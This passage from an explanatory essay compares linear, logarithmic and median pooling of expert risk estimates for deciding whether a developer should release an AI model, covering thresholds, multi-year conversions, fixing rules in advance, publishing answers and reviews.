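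*Average probabilities, not log odds* similarly argues that if you care whether an event's probability is 1% or 3%, the possibility that an expert has good reasons for such an estimate should matter more to you than exactly how tiny another expert's estimate is.

### Does the decision change the best estimate?

Jaime Sevilla, who favours the logarithmic pool as a default, wasn't fully persuaded by Ord's example. Sevilla thinks it assumes that one expert is right and the other has nothing to add. More fundamentally, Sevilla argues that the best probability, given the experts' answers, doesn't depend on how it will be used. On this view, anyone who wants to treat the risk as higher out of caution should do so however they arrived at the estimate.

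Sevilla is right that caution belongs in the threshold. A regulator that fears a missed catastrophe more than a needless delay can lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, and everyone can see the change. If it instead chooses a pooling rule because that rule gives a high estimate, it hides its caution in the calculation.

But this doesn't justify relying on the logarithmic pool's result for the panel, because expected loss depends on the *mean* of the developer's probability distribution for the risk. Even if the experts all misread the same evidence, the logarithmic pool of a small panel underestimates that mean. The correction described earlier raises the estimated risk with the model from 0.14% to about 0.2%, but the risk without it only from 0.044% to about 0.05%, because the experts disagree less about the risk without the model. The expected uplift is then about 0.15 percentage points,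 which is over the threshold.

So the developer should hold the model back even under the assumptions most favorable to the logarithmic pool. The margin is small, and five answers allow only a rough correction. With a larger panel and the same spread, the correction would be smaller, and the developer could use the logarithmic pool almost uncorrected.

### One careless answer

The argument for the linear pool is much weaker if an extreme answer might be a mistake. In the earlier lottery example, nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. Suppose a ticket costs $2, the prize is $100 million, and the nine are right. The ticket is then worth $1, but the linear pool gives a value of about $1 million.

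The logarithmic pool also leads to the wrong decision. It puts the chance of winning at about 1 in 20 million, which makes the ticket worth $5, so you would still buy it. Only the median leads you to keep your money. But a reply to that example used a question about catching a virus. In that case the tenth person had looked up the answer, and the median would have been disastrously wrong. The person who replied also said that if you know most people have the right figure and a few are wrong, you shouldn't average at all.

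The invented panel is vulnerable to the same kind of error. Suppose E thought the model made no difference and meant to write 0.2% a second time, but misplaced the decimal point. Without that slip, the linear uplift would be 0.09 points and the model would pass, so the developer would have spent $1 billion because of a typing error.

Mistakes like this are easy to check for. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested a cybersecurity reviewer by altering three of the twelve probabilities sent for review, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer disputed all three. The test covered only one person, and it shows attention more than good judgement about events that have never happened. Still, estimates from an expert who missed all three errors would be a poor basis for a billion-dollar decision.

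### Ten years instead of one

A decision may depend on the risk over a longer period than the one the experts were asked about. Suppose two experts put a yearly risk at 10% and 0.1%. Their linear pool is 5.05% a year, which comes to 40% over ten years if the risk is the same every year. But if the organisers convert each answer to a ten-year risk before pooling, they get 65% and 1%, which average 33%. A ten-year limit of 35% would lie between the two results.

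| Rule | Pool, then convert to ten years | Convert to ten years, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 33% |
| Logarithmic | 10% | 12% |

As with the risk over a century, converting first is correct if one expert is right. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University says more generally, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that one should definitely not combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. The formula for a ten-year risk is non-linear. With an odd number of experts, the median is the same in either order, because the conversion doesn't change which expert is in the middle.

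For rare events, it hardly matters over a decade whether the organisers pool the estimates first or convert them to ten-year probabilities first. The five-expert panel's linear pool with the model becomes 5.1% over ten years if they pool first and 4.9% if they convert first. The threshold must also change with the period. Koessler and colleagues note that a shorter period calls for a lower limit, so 0.1 points a year corresponds to about one point a decade. They also warn that a twelve-month limit may miss slower harms, such as a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

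The right way to average also depends on the quantity being estimated. Ord imagines two experts who put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision whose value depends on how long the institution lasts. Pooling the probabilities linearly gives an expected life of 20 years, and pooling them logarithmically gives nearly 100. But if one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected life is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505. That is equivalent to a yearly risk of 0.2%, although the same mixture model puts the risk for next year at about 5%.

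### Fixing the rule and the threshold together

A developer that sees the five answers before choosing a rule can always find a respectable argument for the logarithmic pool, and a critic can find one for the linear pool. The obvious protection is to announce the rule, threshold, baseline and period before anyone answers.

The rule and the threshold have to be chosen together, because 0.1 points under one rule is not equivalent to 0.1 points under another. A developer that keeps the logarithmic pool can't reliably compensate by lowering its threshold, because the gap between the pools depends on how much the experts disagree, which nobody knows in advance. On this panel, the linear uplift is 4.7 times the logarithmic one, so the matching threshold would be about 0.02 points. But if five experts all agreed on an uplift of 0.05 points, the model would cross that lower threshold and not the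 original one.

Koessler and colleagues say that a limit set in advance stops companies from deciding afterwards that a risk is acceptable, but gives them more reason to produce a low estimate. Once the pooling rule is fixed too, the easiest way to get a low estimate is to choose the experts. To stay below the threshold under the linear rule, a developer would have to leave out both D and E. Under the logarithmic rule, it could include both, as long as nobody added another expert with the same estimate as E. The experts might also skew their answers. One of five can force action under the linear rule by claiming a large uplift, and a sceptic can lower the logarithmic pool as far as they like by giving a small enough probability.

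One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to have different people assess different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor determines the result. That makes the total harder to manipulate, but because no expert estimates every step, the organisers can't multiply each expert's own steps before pooling. They have to multiply averages instead, which overstated the risk by a factor of about 25 in the earlier example of an attack and a failure of the defences. Using outside assessors, or letting a regulator pick the panel, avoids that problem but gives the developer less control over confidential information.

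A fixed rule can also turn out to be wrong. If D and E later explain that they relied on the same faulty report, the linear pool no longer makes sense, but changing the rule then looks like cheating. A reasonable compromise is to let experts correct factual errors until a stated date, record every correction, and calculate the pool only afterwards.

### Publishing every answer

Publishing all ten numbers from the five experts, along with all three pools, takes almost no effort and lets readers check how much the verdict depends on the rule. They would see that two experts put the uplift at four or more times the threshold and three put it at less than a third of it, which no single pool shows. Morgan goes further and thinks it is generally better to display the range of experts' judgements than to combine them at all, since a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view if the experts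 rely on very different models of the science.

However, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. If it has only a range from 0.01 to 1.8 points, it will have to weigh the answers somehow, probably in private. Publishing the answers works best alongside a rule, fixed in advance, for which of the three pools counts.

Without such a rule, each side can quote whichever of the three published pools supports its position. An expert who gives a high estimate may also face pressure from a developer that funds their work, and one who gives a low estimate may worry about being blamed after a disaster. Removing names from the published estimates helps, but on a panel of five, colleagues can often guess who said 2%. Experts who expect to be identified may move their estimates towards the middle, which would make the published disagreement smaller than the real one.

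### When the verdict depends on the rule

If all three pooled estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, the developer can act without deciding which pooling rule is best. Otherwise, the developer should examine why the experts disagree before choosing a rule.

In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* sets two thresholds for a disease. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats, and in between the doctor orders a test. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in many industries likewise set one limit above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one above which a company must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. They suggest that crossing a limit for AI could mean notifying the board or a regulator, or running further tests, instead of stopping automatically.

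Suppose again that one of the five experts is right, and that an investigation could show the developer which one. The developer would then delay the model only if D or E were right. Its average loss from delays and damage would be $0.5 billion, compared with $1 billion if it always delayed, so it would be worth spending up to $0.5 billion on the investigation. Real investigations seldom settle so much, but even a modest one could reveal that an expert misplaced a decimal point or that two experts used different baselines.

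It also helps to find out which part of the problem the experts disagree about. In the ransomware study, experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than for the probabilities of success at each step. If D and E also disagreed mainly about quantities, the developer could look for evidence on how many people would attempt an attack, and ignore questions on which the panel roughly agreed.

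The main drawback of a review is the time it takes. Holding the model for three months costs $0.25 billion. Releasing it for those three months would cause about $1.1 billion of expected damage under the linear pool, but less than $0.1 billion under either median. The developer therefore can't avoid the choice of rule by calling for a review, because it still has to decide whether to sell the model in the meantime. A review also needs a deadline and a stated default. A panel with a hundredfold spread will nearly always have some disagreement, which a developer could otherwise use as an excuse to keep selling, or a critic could use to delay a model indefinitely.

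Sometimes a less drastic precaution can bring all the pools to the same side of the threshold. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how it is released. The factor is one for public access through an interface, below one for access limited to vetted users, and can be above one if anyone can download the model's weights. If vetting users cut the added risk to a fifth, the linear uplift would fall to 0.09 points and every pool would be under the threshold. But the factor would need good evidence of its own, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on this point. If vetting removed only three quarters of the risk instead of four fifths, the linear uplift would still be over the threshold.
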